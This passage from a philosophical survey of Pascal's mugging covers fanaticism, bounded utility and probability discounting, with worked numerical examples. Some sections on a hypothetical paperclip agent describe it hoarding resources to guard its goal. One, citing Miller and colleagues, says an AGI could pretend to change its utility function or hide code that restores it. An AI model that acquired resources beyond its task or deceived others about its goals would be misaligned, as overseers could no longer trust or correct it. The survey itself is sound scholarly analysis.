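These steps do not assume expected utility. An agent who maximises expected utility is fanatical if her utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. Other theories face the same choice. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent might multiply a prize's utility by the square of its probability. If her utility equals value, she refuses the standard offer, a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units for a price of 5, because that chance is worth only 10^-5 units to her. But she accepts if the stranger raises the prize to 10^21 units, because the chance is then worth 10. A theory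 that ignores probabilities below a threshold avoids fanaticism, but it is timid at the threshold, where no prize makes up for a slight further drop in probability.

A parallel argument applies to harms. Either the agent prefers 1,000 years of misery for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer finite period, or at some point she chooses a far longer period of misery over a shorter one because the longer one is very slightly less likely.

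Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitivity, which the philosopher Larry Temkin has defended at length. An agent who likes each of the devil's trades but prefers the first ticket to the last cannot settle on any ticket, because she always prefers another to the one she holds. Most of the debate therefore concerns the other two options.

Timidity about years of life may seem reasonable, since a person might grow bored after a million years. It is harder to accept for lives saved, because the people saved later have no less to lose. Timidity also protects an agent less than it seems to. It requires only that she refuse at some point to trade a lower chance of success for a larger payoff, and if she refuses only after her chance has fallen to one in a trillion, she would still pay many muggers.

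### Small losses and changes of scale

Beckstead and Thomas add an argument in which each step sacrifices little. A raffle gives a machine a 10% chance of being activated, and if activated, it saves 1,000 people. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large, would be no better. Now suppose an engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 people, but one activation in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. Her next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it goes wrong. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves 10^1003 people with probability 9.9% and otherwise nobody. Each redesign saves ten times as many people if it works and, at worst, one fewer than the previous design. The timid theory has to say that at least one redesign is not an improvement.

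*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) presents opponents of fanaticism with a dilemma that starts from Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every outcome of two prospects by the same positive number does not change which is better. If saving one person for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 2,000.

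Suppose someone holds that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 100 for certain. If a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^9 people were better than saving one for certain, then by Scale Independence the same chance of saving 10^11 would be better than saving 100 for certain, which she denies. The same argument applies to any other number, so she must hold that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving even one for certain. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that saving any number of people at the lower probability is no better than saving one at the higher. She might have to say, for example, that a 0.10000% chance of saving 10^100 people is no better than a 0.10001% chance of saving one.

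Agents with bounded utility violate Scale Independence, while agents who ignore small probabilities draw a sharp line of this kind. The dilemma shows the drawback of each policy, but it gives anyone who doubts Scale Independence little reason to accept fanaticism. Among expected-utility maximisers whose worst outcome is zero, only those whose utility is proportional to a positive power of value, such as value itself or its square root, satisfy the principle. All of these utility functions are unbounded, so for an expected-utility maximiser, accepting the principle comes close to assuming fanaticism.

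### Events the agent cannot affect

Other arguments start from the idea that an agent can decide what to do without knowing what is happening in places she cannot affect. Separability is one way to make this idea precise: if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant prospect to both.

Beckstead and Thomas use this idea to support the devil's trades. Suppose an agent can have either a 99.9% chance of saving a million people or a 0.1% chance of saving one person, in the cases where the larger rescue would fail. The first is clearly better. Now suppose one person in a distant galaxy will survive in exactly the cases where the larger rescue would succeed. If we count her too, the agent is choosing between a 99.9% chance of 1,000,001 survivors and one survivor for certain. By Separability, the first option is still better, so it is worth giving up one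 certain survivor for a slightly less certain chance of over a million. The same reasoning supports each later trade.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, reaches the conclusion without a long series of trades. A small example shows how. There are four equally likely states of the world, and the numbers are lives saved:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
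| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus galaxy | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the galaxy included, the safe option gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives, and the risky option gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3 or 5. The risky option is therefore better by stochastic dominance, which ranks one prospect above another if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. By Separability, the risky option is also better without the galaxy.

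The same construction works with ten billion states. Let the safe option give 5 units of value, and let the galaxy contain 0, 5, 10 or more units, rising by 5 from each state to the next. The risky option is then better if its prize exceeds 5 × 10^10 units. The standard offer's prize is about 20,000 times larger than that, so the agent should pay the mugger. The argument has three premises:

1. A prospect that stochastically dominates another is better.
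2. Adding the same distant prospect to two options does not change which is better.
3. A gain in one place can always make up for a loss in another, as it can if only the total number of lives matters.

Together they imply fanaticism. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) gives a similar proof in which the distant lives are on the planet Kepler-186f.

### The Indus Valley

In those examples, events in the galaxy happen to be correlated with the agent's gamble. Wilkinson's main argument, which he calls the Indology objection after the study of Indian history and culture, does not rely on this odd correlation.

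Suppose a risky option is no better than a safe one. The agent is also unsure how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know relatively little about. This uncertainty is independent of her gamble. If it is wide enough and its tails are heavy enough, the combined value of the risky option and the valley stochastically dominates the combined value of the safe option and the valley. An agent who cares about the total value of the world should then choose the risky option.

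She could instead spend years on research and find out exactly how much value the valley contained. Wilkinson assumes Background Independence, the principle that adding a known amount of value to every outcome does not change which option is better. So whatever she discovers, she will conclude that the risky option is no better. She considers it better now, even though she knows that any discovery would change her mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. To rule it out, he relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection, which says that if A would not be better than B whatever the answer to a question, then A is not better than B now.

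Someone could reject Background Independence instead, but then her choices may depend on known facts about the distant past. Population ethicists call this the Egyptology objection, because it seems absurd that a decision about the future should depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

This objection is serious, but it also applies to some fanatical agents. The second coastguard, whose utility is the square root of the number of lives, has unbounded utility and is a fanatic. She prefers a boat that saves 4 people to a helicopter with an even chance of saving 10. If 100 other people are already safe and she counts them too, the boat gives √104, or about 10.20, and the helicopter gives an average of √110 and √100, or about 10.24, so she sends the helicopter. The unaffected people change her choice because her utility function is curved, and it is still curved even though it is unbounded.

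### Russell's objections

Russell argues that both arguments rely on principles that cannot all be true. The first conflict is between stochastic dominance and Separability. Let W be a St Petersburg game that saves 2, 4, 8, ... people with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Let X and Y be two games that each save 1, 3, 7, ... people with the same probabilities, so that W stochastically dominates both.

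We can use one extra coin to link the three games. If it lands heads, X saves one person and Y saves one fewer than twice the number W saves. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. X and Y then each have exactly the probabilities just described. For example, X saves one person with probability 1/2, when the extra coin lands heads, and three people with probability 1/4, when the extra coin lands tails and W saves two.

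Now suppose X is played here and Y in a distant galaxy. One game saves one person and the other saves one fewer than twice as many people as W, so together they always save twice as many as W. Two copies of W, one in each place, save the same number. But by Separability, replacing X with W here is an improvement, and so is replacing Y with W in the galaxy. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than X and Y together, even though both pairs save the same number of people in every outcome.

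If only the total number of lives matters, Separability and stochastic dominance cannot both hold. Russell keeps stochastic dominance because he sees no reason why it should matter which coins decide a gamble. A defender of fanaticism can limit Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, which avoids the contradiction and still supports the four-state argument. Russell replies that the original reason for Separability, that distant events are irrelevant, applies equally to infinite prospects. This weakens the case for the limited principle but does not refute it, because a rule can hold in finite cases and fail in infinite ones. For example, reordering the terms never changes a finite sum, although it can change the infinite sum in the Pasadena game. Kosonen leaves open whether a principle's failure in infinite cases counts against it in finite ones.

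Russell's objection to the Indus Valley argument is more damaging, because fanaticism itself is inconsistent with two of its premises. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic of any kind must rank some gamble above all its prizes, whether or not she maximises expected utility:

- Start with saving one person. By fanaticism, there is a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than saving one person for certain.
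- There is also a prize x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, a prize x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x₂ for certain, and so on.
- A gamble that gives each prize xₙ with probability 1/2^n is at least as good as its chance of xₙ alone, so it is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. This holds for every n, so the gamble is better than every prize it offers.

If two such gambles are played independently and every prize in the second is slightly larger, the second is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever finite prize the second pays will be no better than the first gamble, which the agent has yet to play. By Negative Reflection, the second gamble is therefore not better now. Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false, so adding Background Independence cannot produce a sound argument that it is true. Lin faced the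 same difficulty with two St Petersburg games, and Kosonen shows that any fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance is vulnerable to the same dealer.

If infinitely good outcomes are possible, a fanatic would pursue one at any probability above zero. For every such probability, she prefers that chance of some finite prize to a given sure good, so she must also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize. Strong enough evidence against a particular finite prize can make her give it up, but no evidence would make her give up an infinite prize unless it reduced the probability to zero.

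### Weaker principles

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson answers Russell by limiting Separability to distant events that are independent of the agent's options. The limited principle still covers events in the Indus Valley but not Russell's linked games. As far as Wilkinson can tell, it is consistent with both stochastic dominance and fanaticism.

He considers several reasons for stopping there. One is that we should keep as much of Separability as stochastic dominance and transitivity allow. Another relies on the sure-thing principle for infinitely many possibilities, but that principle conflicts with fanaticism, as Lin's case showed. Wilkinson therefore turns to a weaker version for cases where, whatever the agent discovers, they are still comparing the same two options with a constant added to both. This restriction is more natural than a ban on infinite prospects, since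 research into the Indus Valley leaves the original choice unchanged.

However, the new principle implies much more than fanaticism. Whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes the first stochastically dominant. The cautious coastguard would therefore have to send the helicopter. Anyone who considers her choice reasonable has reason to reject the principle, whatever they think about tiny probabilities. Wilkinson's argument is most persuasive to people who already think that an agent should be risk-neutral about lives.

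Russell tries a different weakening, replacing Negative Reflection with Savage's original sure-thing principle, which covers only finitely many possibilities and is consistent with fanaticism. Combined with stochastic dominance, Background Independence and some assumptions about comparing and exchanging outcomes, this principle implies fanaticism about either gains or losses.

In one of his examples, an agent avoids the first but not the second. Let the utility of n happy lives be −2^-n, which never rises above zero. Adding k lives to every outcome divides every utility by 2^k and leaves the ranking unchanged, so Background Independence holds without fanaticism about gains. But if negative values of n represent miserable lives, the utility of 20 such lives is −2^20, or about minus a million. The agent then considers a 1 in 1,024 chance of 20 miserable lives slightly worse than 10 for certain.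 For any smaller probability, some larger number of miserable lives has the same effect. So she would refuse the standard offer but give in to the standard threat.

### How much the intuition counts

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd to give up something valuable for almost no chance of success. Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that in real decisions with very high stakes, people naturally wonder whether their evidence is reliable or someone is tricking them. These doubts may also affect their intuitions about thought experiments that rule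 out unreliable evidence and trickery.

These are good reasons to doubt the intuition, but they also apply to the intuitions on the other side. Nobody can imagine the difference between 10^693 and 10^694 years, so the feeling that each of the devil's trades is worth taking is no more reliable. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that no one can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality, which suggests that opponents of fanaticism have to give up some of them anyway.

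The philosopher Bradley Monton supports the intuition with an argument about the long run. Maximising expected value works out well for someone who repeats a gamble often enough, but a human life is too short to do that when the chance of success is tiny. Wilkinson answers that the decisions of many people together determine how well the world goes. If eight billion people each took an independent gamble with a 10^-10 chance of success, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one of them succeeded. But fanaticism covers every probability above zero, so however many people there are, a fanatic will accept some gambles that would almost certainly fail for all of them.

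### The positions that remain

Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and Kosonen also considers the debate inconclusive. A fanatic can keep Separability for finite prospects or independent events, but she has to explain why it fails more generally. Russell argues that restricting Separability in this way removes much of fanaticism's appeal, since people often accept fanaticism as part of a simple theory in which every life counts equally and expected value settles every choice.

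An opponent of fanaticism can keep Separability by setting a separate limit on the value of each region of the universe and adding up those values. But then some losses in one region may be too large for any gain elsewhere to offset. If a distant galaxy is close to its limit, no number of additional happy lives there would make up for a massacre here. She can instead apply one bounded utility function to the total, so that location does not matter, and accept that distant lives affect how she should choose here. She could also treat stochastic dominance as the only requirement of rational choice, which would leave many fanatical gambles neither better nor worse than safe options.

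Separate regional limits suit the paperclip agent poorly because they would lead it to make fewer paperclips in total if that spread them more evenly between galaxies. A bounded function of the total still ranks more paperclips above fewer, but an agent with such a function might build a different factory on Earth if it learned that a galaxy it could never reach already contained 10^20 paperclips.

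## Bounded utility functions

A utility function is bounded if no outcome's utility lies above some fixed number or below another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounding utility because the St Petersburg paradox cannot otherwise be avoided. The proof that a bound works is short. If every utility lies between −M and M, and a prospect gives utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

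p₁|u₁| + p₂|u₂| + … ≤ p₁M + p₂M + … = M(p₁ + p₂ + …) = M.

If utility is bounded, the absolute values of the probability-weighted utilities have a finite sum. The expected utility is therefore finite and the same in whatever order the terms are added, even in the Pasadena game. This holds whatever the probabilities are, so it also covers an agent with a universal prior.

### Two curves and a cap

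Two simple formulas turn an unlimited value v into a utility below K, for v of zero or more:

- The hyperbolic curve: u(v) = Kv/(K + v)
- The exponential curve: u(v) = K(1 − e^(−v/K))

Both start at zero with a slope of 1, so small gains count almost in full. A cruder option is a cap, which sets utility equal to v up to K and equal to K from there on. With K at one million, the three give these utilities:

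| Value | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 999.5 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,909 | 95,163 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 632,121 | 1 million |
| 10 million | 909,091 | 999,955 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 999,001 | just under 1 million | 1 million |

The hyperbolic curve approaches its limit more slowly than the exponential curve. It reaches 90% of its limit at 9K and 99.9% at 999K, while the exponential curve reaches those levels at about 2.3K and 6.9K. With the hyperbolic curve and K at one million, a St Petersburg game with lives as prizes is worth about 19.4 guaranteed lives, and doubling K adds about one more life.

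Neither formula works for losses as it stands. The hyperbolic one is undefined at v = −K, and the exponential one falls without limit, so a loss of 10K has a utility of about −22,000K. The usual solution is to make the utility of a loss the negative of the utility of an equal gain. The hyperbolic curve then becomes Kv/(K + |v|), which stays between −K and K.

An agent with a mirrored utility curve is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. If losses have no limit, every bounded utility curve makes the agent risk-seeking over some range of losses, because a rising curve that never flattened as losses grew would eventually fall below any lower bound.

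### The standard offer and the standard threat

Suppose an agent has a mirrored hyperbolic curve with K = 10^6 and counts gains and losses from its current position. In the standard offer, it can give up 5 units for a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units. The prize has a utility just under 10^6, so the chance of winning it adds at most 10^6 × 10^-10 = 0.0001 to expected utility. Giving up 5 units lowers utility by almost exactly 5, so the agent refuses. It would refuse even if the stranger promised 3↑↑↑3 units.

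The agent would accept only if K × 10^-10 exceeded 5, so K must be greater than about 5 × 10^10. If K is 10^6, the stranger would have to convince the agent that his chance of delivering is better than 1 in 200,000.

The same reasoning applies to the standard threat. Refusing carries a 10^-10 chance of losing 10^15 units, which lowers expected utility by at most 0.0001, while paying lowers it by about 5. The agent therefore refuses unless the bound K exceeds about 5 × 10^10. This result depends on utility also being bounded below. If an agent applied the exponential formula to losses without mirroring it, its utility would have no lower bound, and it would pay to avoid a 10^-10 chance of losing just 11 million units. At the same probability, an agent whose utility equals value would pay only if the threatened loss exceeded 50 billion units.

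An agent with bounded utility still places some value on any chance of a great prize, so a mugger who keeps coming back might take all its money, as Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. In this example the agent would pay up to 0.0001 units each time. It would lose 1,000 units only after ten million demands, and by then it would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the prize. The agent with unbounded utility lost the same amount after 200 demands, for a 1 in 50 million chance.

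### Aumann's argument from a long life

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Aumann's 1977 argument for bounded utility, which does not involve infinite sums. If a person's utility is unbounded, then for any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, some outcome is so good that she should give up a long and happy life for that chance of it and otherwise die. If death has a utility of 0 and the long life has a utility of 1, the outcome only needs a utility above a trillion. Aumann thought such a choice very unreasonable.

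The argument also suggests how high the bound should be. Suppose a person would never trade her long life for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of some other outcome and death otherwise, whatever that outcome is. Then, if death has utility zero, no outcome can have more than a million times the utility of that life for her.

Lehmann replies that the argument does not rule out infinite utilities. A long life might be infinitely good, with no outcome better than it, and then a small chance of another outcome could not compensate for losing it. But someone who holds this view and puts a finite value on money could not accept even the slightest extra risk of death for any sum, and people accept such risks every day.

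Aumann's premise rules out fanaticism when the agent stakes her own life, and it is plausible there because she may doubt that anything could be so much better for her. It is less plausible when the prize is other people's lives. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) accepts that it may seem implausible for any outcome to justify risking humanity's survival for a tiny chance of achieving it. He still defends unbounded utility because he finds it harder to believe that saving additional lives ever becomes trivial.

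### Choosing the limit

A low limit protects the agent from muggers but makes it pass up large benefits at good odds. With the hyperbolic curve and K at one million lives, a health agency would rather save a million people for certain than take an even chance of saving all eight billion people alive. The certain rescue has a utility of 500,000, and an even chance of saving any number of people has a lower expected utility.

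Raising K to 10^10 fixes this case, since the even chance is then worth about 2.2 billion and the certain rescue about a million. The agency still refuses the standard offer, because the prize adds at most 1 to expected utility. But it would accept if the stranger's chance of delivering were a hundred times higher, at 10^-8.

Evidence about the world cannot determine where K should lie between these values, because K describes how the agent trades probability against value. A bounded utility function also gives the same verdict on a mugger's promise and a well-studied long shot with the same probability and payoff. Suppose an asteroid defence project uses resources that could otherwise save 5 people and has a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^15 future lives. These figures match the standard offer, so an agent with K = 10^6 rejects the project however carefully astronomers have estimated the chance.

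### Where to start counting

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as Goodsell notes, but the amount of value the curve starts from matters because it determines where the curve is steep and where it is flat.

Restarting the curve from the agent's current position before every decision leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose an agent with a mirrored hyperbolic curve and K = 10^6 can have a million paperclips for certain or an even chance of five million. It takes the million, which has a utility of 500,000, because the gamble has an expected utility of only about 417,000. Someone then offers to swap the million for the gamble it just turned down. Counting from its new position, the agent now has an even chance of gaining four million or losing one million. The expected utility of swapping is (800,000 − 500,000)/2 = 150,000, so it swaps.

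The agent can avoid this by always counting from the same point, such as a world with no paperclips. But then its response to a mugger depends on how many paperclips it already has. If it has V paperclips and a hyperbolic curve, one more adds about K²/(K + V)² to its utility, and the largest prize adds no more than K²/(K + V). The prize is therefore worth up to K + V times as much as one more paperclip. The agent will give up 5 paperclips for a 10^-10 chance of a large enough prize whenever K + V exceeds 5 × 10^10. With K at one million and V at 100 billion, it accepts the standard offer.

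Threats are an even greater problem. Suppose the agent has 10^15 paperclips, and a mugger's threat creates a 10^-10 chance that it will lose them all. An agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips would give up to 100,000 of them to remove the risk. The agent with the hyperbolic curve would give up to about 90 trillion, or 9% of its stock, because nearly all of its utility comes from the first few million paperclips and losing those 90 trillion would barely reduce it.

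With the exponential curve, the largest prize is worth K times as much as the next paperclip, however many the agent already has. If K is one million, the agent therefore always refuses the standard offer. But it would give up all but about 23 million of its 10^15 paperclips to remove the threat.

### Caution near the limit

Close to the limit, further gains matter so little that a trivial harm can outweigh them. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one option gives 10^10 happy years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, the agent chooses the first option to avoid the extra second of misery.

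How soon this happens depends on the curve. With K at one million years, the exponential curve leaves less than 10^-4,000 units of utility to gain beyond 10^10 years, so the agent refuses the extra second. The hyperbolic curve leaves about 100 units, as much as the first 100 years of happy life add, so the agent accepts it. With the hyperbolic curve, the agent would refuse if the shorter life lasted 10^20 years, because the remaining gain would be worth only about a third of a second.

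Goodsell describes a similar case, due to McGee, in which an agent with a bounded utility function gives up an even chance of saving 99n lives for an even chance of giving someone a chocolate bar. The agent does this when n is so large that saving n people already brings utility close to its limit.

He also considers the same choice arising for many groups at once. Suppose there are a million groups of ten people, and the agent can either save one person from each group for certain or toss a single coin that saves everyone on heads and nobody on tails. For one group, an agent with a hyperbolic curve and K = 10^6 would toss the coin, because an even chance of saving ten people has an expected utility of about 5, while saving one has a utility of about 1. For all the groups together, the agent would choose the certain rescue, because saving a million people has a utility of 500,000, while an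 even chance of saving ten million has an expected utility of about 455,000.

If a lottery decides which member of each group is saved, every person has a 10% chance of survival under the certain rescue and a 50% chance with the coin. The agent chose the certain rescue, which is worse for all ten million people. Kosonen proves that any agent that maximises a bounded function of total well-being, when that total can grow without limit, will in some cases choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

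One could defend the agent's choice as a precaution against everyone dying together. If each group had its own coin, about five million people would almost certainly survive, and the agent would choose the coin flips. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish this defence from the claim that value has a limit. If risk aversion explains the bound, saving ten times as many people is still ten times as good, but the extra good does not justify the risk.

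However, the necessary aversion to risk is extreme. The same agent would rather save a billion people for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number. It also seeks risk when facing losses, and would rather take an even chance of losing all eight billion people alive than lose one million for certain. Beckstead and Thomas consider this attitude to losses especially implausible.

### Distant and doubtful value

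If utility depends on the total value in the universe, events the agent cannot affect can bring utility close to its upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then be trivial if enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies.

The exponential curve partly avoids this problem. As with the utility function −2^-n in Russell's example, adding a known amount to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as totals never fall below zero. The same is true if the distant amount is uncertain but independent of the agent's options. The hyperbolic curve lacks this property.

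Neither curve prevents the agent from betting on unlikely accounts of the past. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas call Lingering Doubt, the historians of a utopia describe a long and happy past but cannot rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records. Suppose the records describe 10^12 happy lives, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that they are false and the true total is close to zero. A first policy adds a billion happy lives if the records are true, and a second adds a thousand only if they are false. With the hyperbolic curve and K = 10^6, the first policy adds about 0.001 to expected utility and the second about 0.01, so the agent chooses the second, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

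### Goals that saturate and goals with a cap

An artificial agent's behavior depends on whether its utility levels off gradually or stops at a cap. The hyperbolic and exponential curves always rise, so an agent with either one ranks certain outcomes exactly as an unbounded agent would, and the limit affects only how it chooses between gambles. An agent that values paperclips would still turn another planet into paperclips if it could do so without risking or giving up anything it values.

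If an agent's utility is capped, it has no reason to acquire more of a good once it reaches the cap. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with someone who enjoys ice cream up to 32 tablespoons and gets no enjoyment from more than that. If the St Petersburg prizes are tablespoons of ice cream, the game has an expected utility of 6, and the calculation is the same as for a bank that can pay at most 32 dollars. Likewise, an agent whose utility stops increasing at one million paperclips is indifferent between having a million for certain and having a trillion.

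But an agent can rarely be certain that it has reached the cap. Suppose it has counted a million paperclips and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its sensors are faulty and it has none. Reducing that chance to one in ten million raises its expected utility by 0.9. If its goal includes nothing else, it has reason to spend any resources it can get on recounting the paperclips, guarding them and making spares. Each further precaution helps less, but the agent prefers to continue as long as the next one helps at all. An agent with a saturating goal has the same reason to guard what it has, and it also has reason to get more.

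Designers could make the agent stop by penalizing resource use. If each unit of resources used subtracts 0.0001 units of utility, an agent with a cap of one million stops when another unit would raise its chance of success by less than 10^-10. The designers would then have to decide what counts as using resources and how large the penalty should be, and bounding the paperclip part of the goal doesn't determine either.

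### Agents that change their own utility functions

An agent with unbounded utility might also decide to bound it. Normally an agent has a reason to keep its goal, because it judges any change by the goal it already has. An agent that aims to maximize paperclips would reject a switch to thumbtacks because it would expect fewer paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception. If others can see at least part of the agent's utility function and will treat it better after a change, changing the function may lead to more paperclips.

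In one of their examples, an agent visibly changes its utility function to assign a large loss to giving in to blackmail, which will probably deter attempts. They suggest that an agent might similarly make itself immune to Pascal's mugging. Otherwise, a mugger who threatens to destroy paperclips across the universe could succeed with a credibility of only 10^-12. They do not specify the new utility function, but a bounded one could work.

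Miller and colleagues raise the difficulty of defining blackmail without also ruling out ordinary trade, such as a barista withholding a coffee until the customer pays. An agent with bounded utility needs no such definition, because the bound limits what is at stake in every deal. However, the bound offers little protection against ordinary blackmail. With K at one million, the agent would still give up almost 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000.

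Bounding its utility function must also look worthwhile to the agent under the original, unbounded function. In the standard threat, paying loses the agent 5 units of utility, and refusing loses it 100,000 in expectation. Suppose that paying always removes the danger and that there is no danger unless someone makes the threat. Bounding then benefits the agent only if it deters all but one in 20,000 of the muggers who would otherwise come. The agent would also give up every future version of the standard offer, each of which it values at about 100,000 units. De Blanc's theorems imply that an agent with a universal prior may be unable to make this comparison.

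Muggers must also believe the change is real. Miller and colleagues point out that the agent would gain more by pretending to change, or by hiding a program that later restores its old utility function, so others have reason to be suspicious. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to influence how they treat it, so it lacks this reason to change its utility function.

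## Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities

An agent with unbounded utility can refuse a mugger if it treats very unlikely possibilities as impossible when it makes decisions. It can still believe that the mugger has one chance in ten billion of keeping his promise, but the promise no longer affects what it does. Philosophers call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it soon after he invented the St Petersburg game.

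### From Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus's uncle Jacob Bernoulli had argued that people must often treat near-certainty as certainty. Neugebauer quotes him suggesting that magistrates should fix the level of probability required, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000. Nicolaus applied the idea to gambling in a 1714 letter to Montmort (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, Bernoulli 2013). He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation.

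In 1728 he tried to put a number on this for a version of the game with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. He thought no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play, because such a person considers it impossible to win that much. The chance of winning 32 coins or more is 1/32, so this person must treat any probability of 1/32 or less as zero. The 16-coin prize also has a probability of 1/32, so this person ignores it too, and the game is worth 2 coins. In 1732 he gave Daniel Bernoulli another calculation, which ignored only the prizes above 20 coins and put the game's value at 2½ coins.

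He admitted that no exact limit could be found, since there is hardly more reason to ignore a probability of 1/100 than one of 1/99. Cramer replied that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero.

Kosonen lists the thresholds that later writers chose. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that danger. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton revived the rule in 2019 in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that maximising expected utility can needlessly give people a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, slightly less than the chance of fifty tails in a row,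 but he thinks others may reasonably choose differently.

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas J. J. Smith makes the weaker claim that a rational agent may, but need not, ignore outcomes of sufficiently low probability. He developed the idea for the Pasadena game, where ignoring the unlikely prizes leaves a finite sum. His threshold can vary between decisions, and for a gamble with finitely many outcomes it can be lower than all of their probabilities. An agent may therefore refuse the standard offer, a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units for a price of 5, but doesn't have to.

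### Three versions of the rule

Let t be the threshold. Kosonen distinguishes several ways of applying it, including these three:

- Outcome discounting: ignore every outcome with a probability below t. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and calculate the expected utility.
- State discounting: divide the possibilities into states of the world, so that each option has one result in each state. Ignore every state with a probability below t, rescale the rest and compare the options' expected utilities.
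- Tail discounting: list an option's outcomes from worst to best. Remove a total probability of t from each end, rescale what is left and calculate the expected utility.

Outcome discounting depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the threshold t is 1/1,000, and a rescue team can either save 5 people for certain or try for a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The attempt has an expected value of 10 lives, so the team makes it. But now suppose the survivors would land at one of twenty harbours, all equally likely. If we count each harbour as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1/2,000. The team then ignores all twenty and saves the 5, although it doesn't care which harbour the survivors reach. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses this problem as "partition sensitivity".

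Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them, which merges the harbours. But the number of survivors might also vary. If a successful attempt is equally likely to save any number from 991 to 1,010, there are again twenty outcomes, each with a probability of 1/2,000, and the team isn't indifferent between them. Outcome discounting then gives the attempt no value, and so does state discounting, because the twenty outcomes belong to twenty different states.

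Pruss (2022) gives a more extreme example in *How to discount small probabilities*. A game pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and N, where N is so large that every result has a probability below the threshold. The game is clearly worth playing, but outcome discounting leaves nothing to evaluate. Smith avoids this by never setting the threshold above the probability of a gamble's most likely outcome. That doesn't help the rescue team, whose most likely outcome, with a probability of 99%, is saving nobody.

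Tail discounting solves the team's problem. If success always saves 1,000 people, the rule removes 0.1% of the probability from each end and leaves a 0.9% chance of success. After rescaling, the attempt is worth 0.009 × 1,000/0.998, or about 9.02 lives. If the number saved varies from 991 to 1,010, the rule removes only the two best results, and the attempt is worth about 9.01 lives. The team makes the attempt in both cases.

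Tail discounting also makes every expectation finite, provided that each outcome has a finite utility, because the utilities that remain after we remove the tails lie between two finite numbers. With t at 10^-9, the St Petersburg game is worth about 29.9 dollars. An agent with a universal prior also gets finite expected utilities, which would otherwise diverge by de Blanc's theorems.

### Dominance and cycles

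Outcome discounting can make an agent indifferent to a free lottery ticket. If a ticket has a negligible chance of winning a million dollars and otherwise pays nothing, the rule ranks it equal to no ticket at all. Discounters can answer this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. But Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Let t be 0.03, and compare two prospects that both pay nothing 49% of the time:

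- A pays 10 dollars with probability 0.50 and 100 dollars with probability 0.01.
- B pays 10 dollars with probability 0.49 and 100 dollars with probability 0.02.

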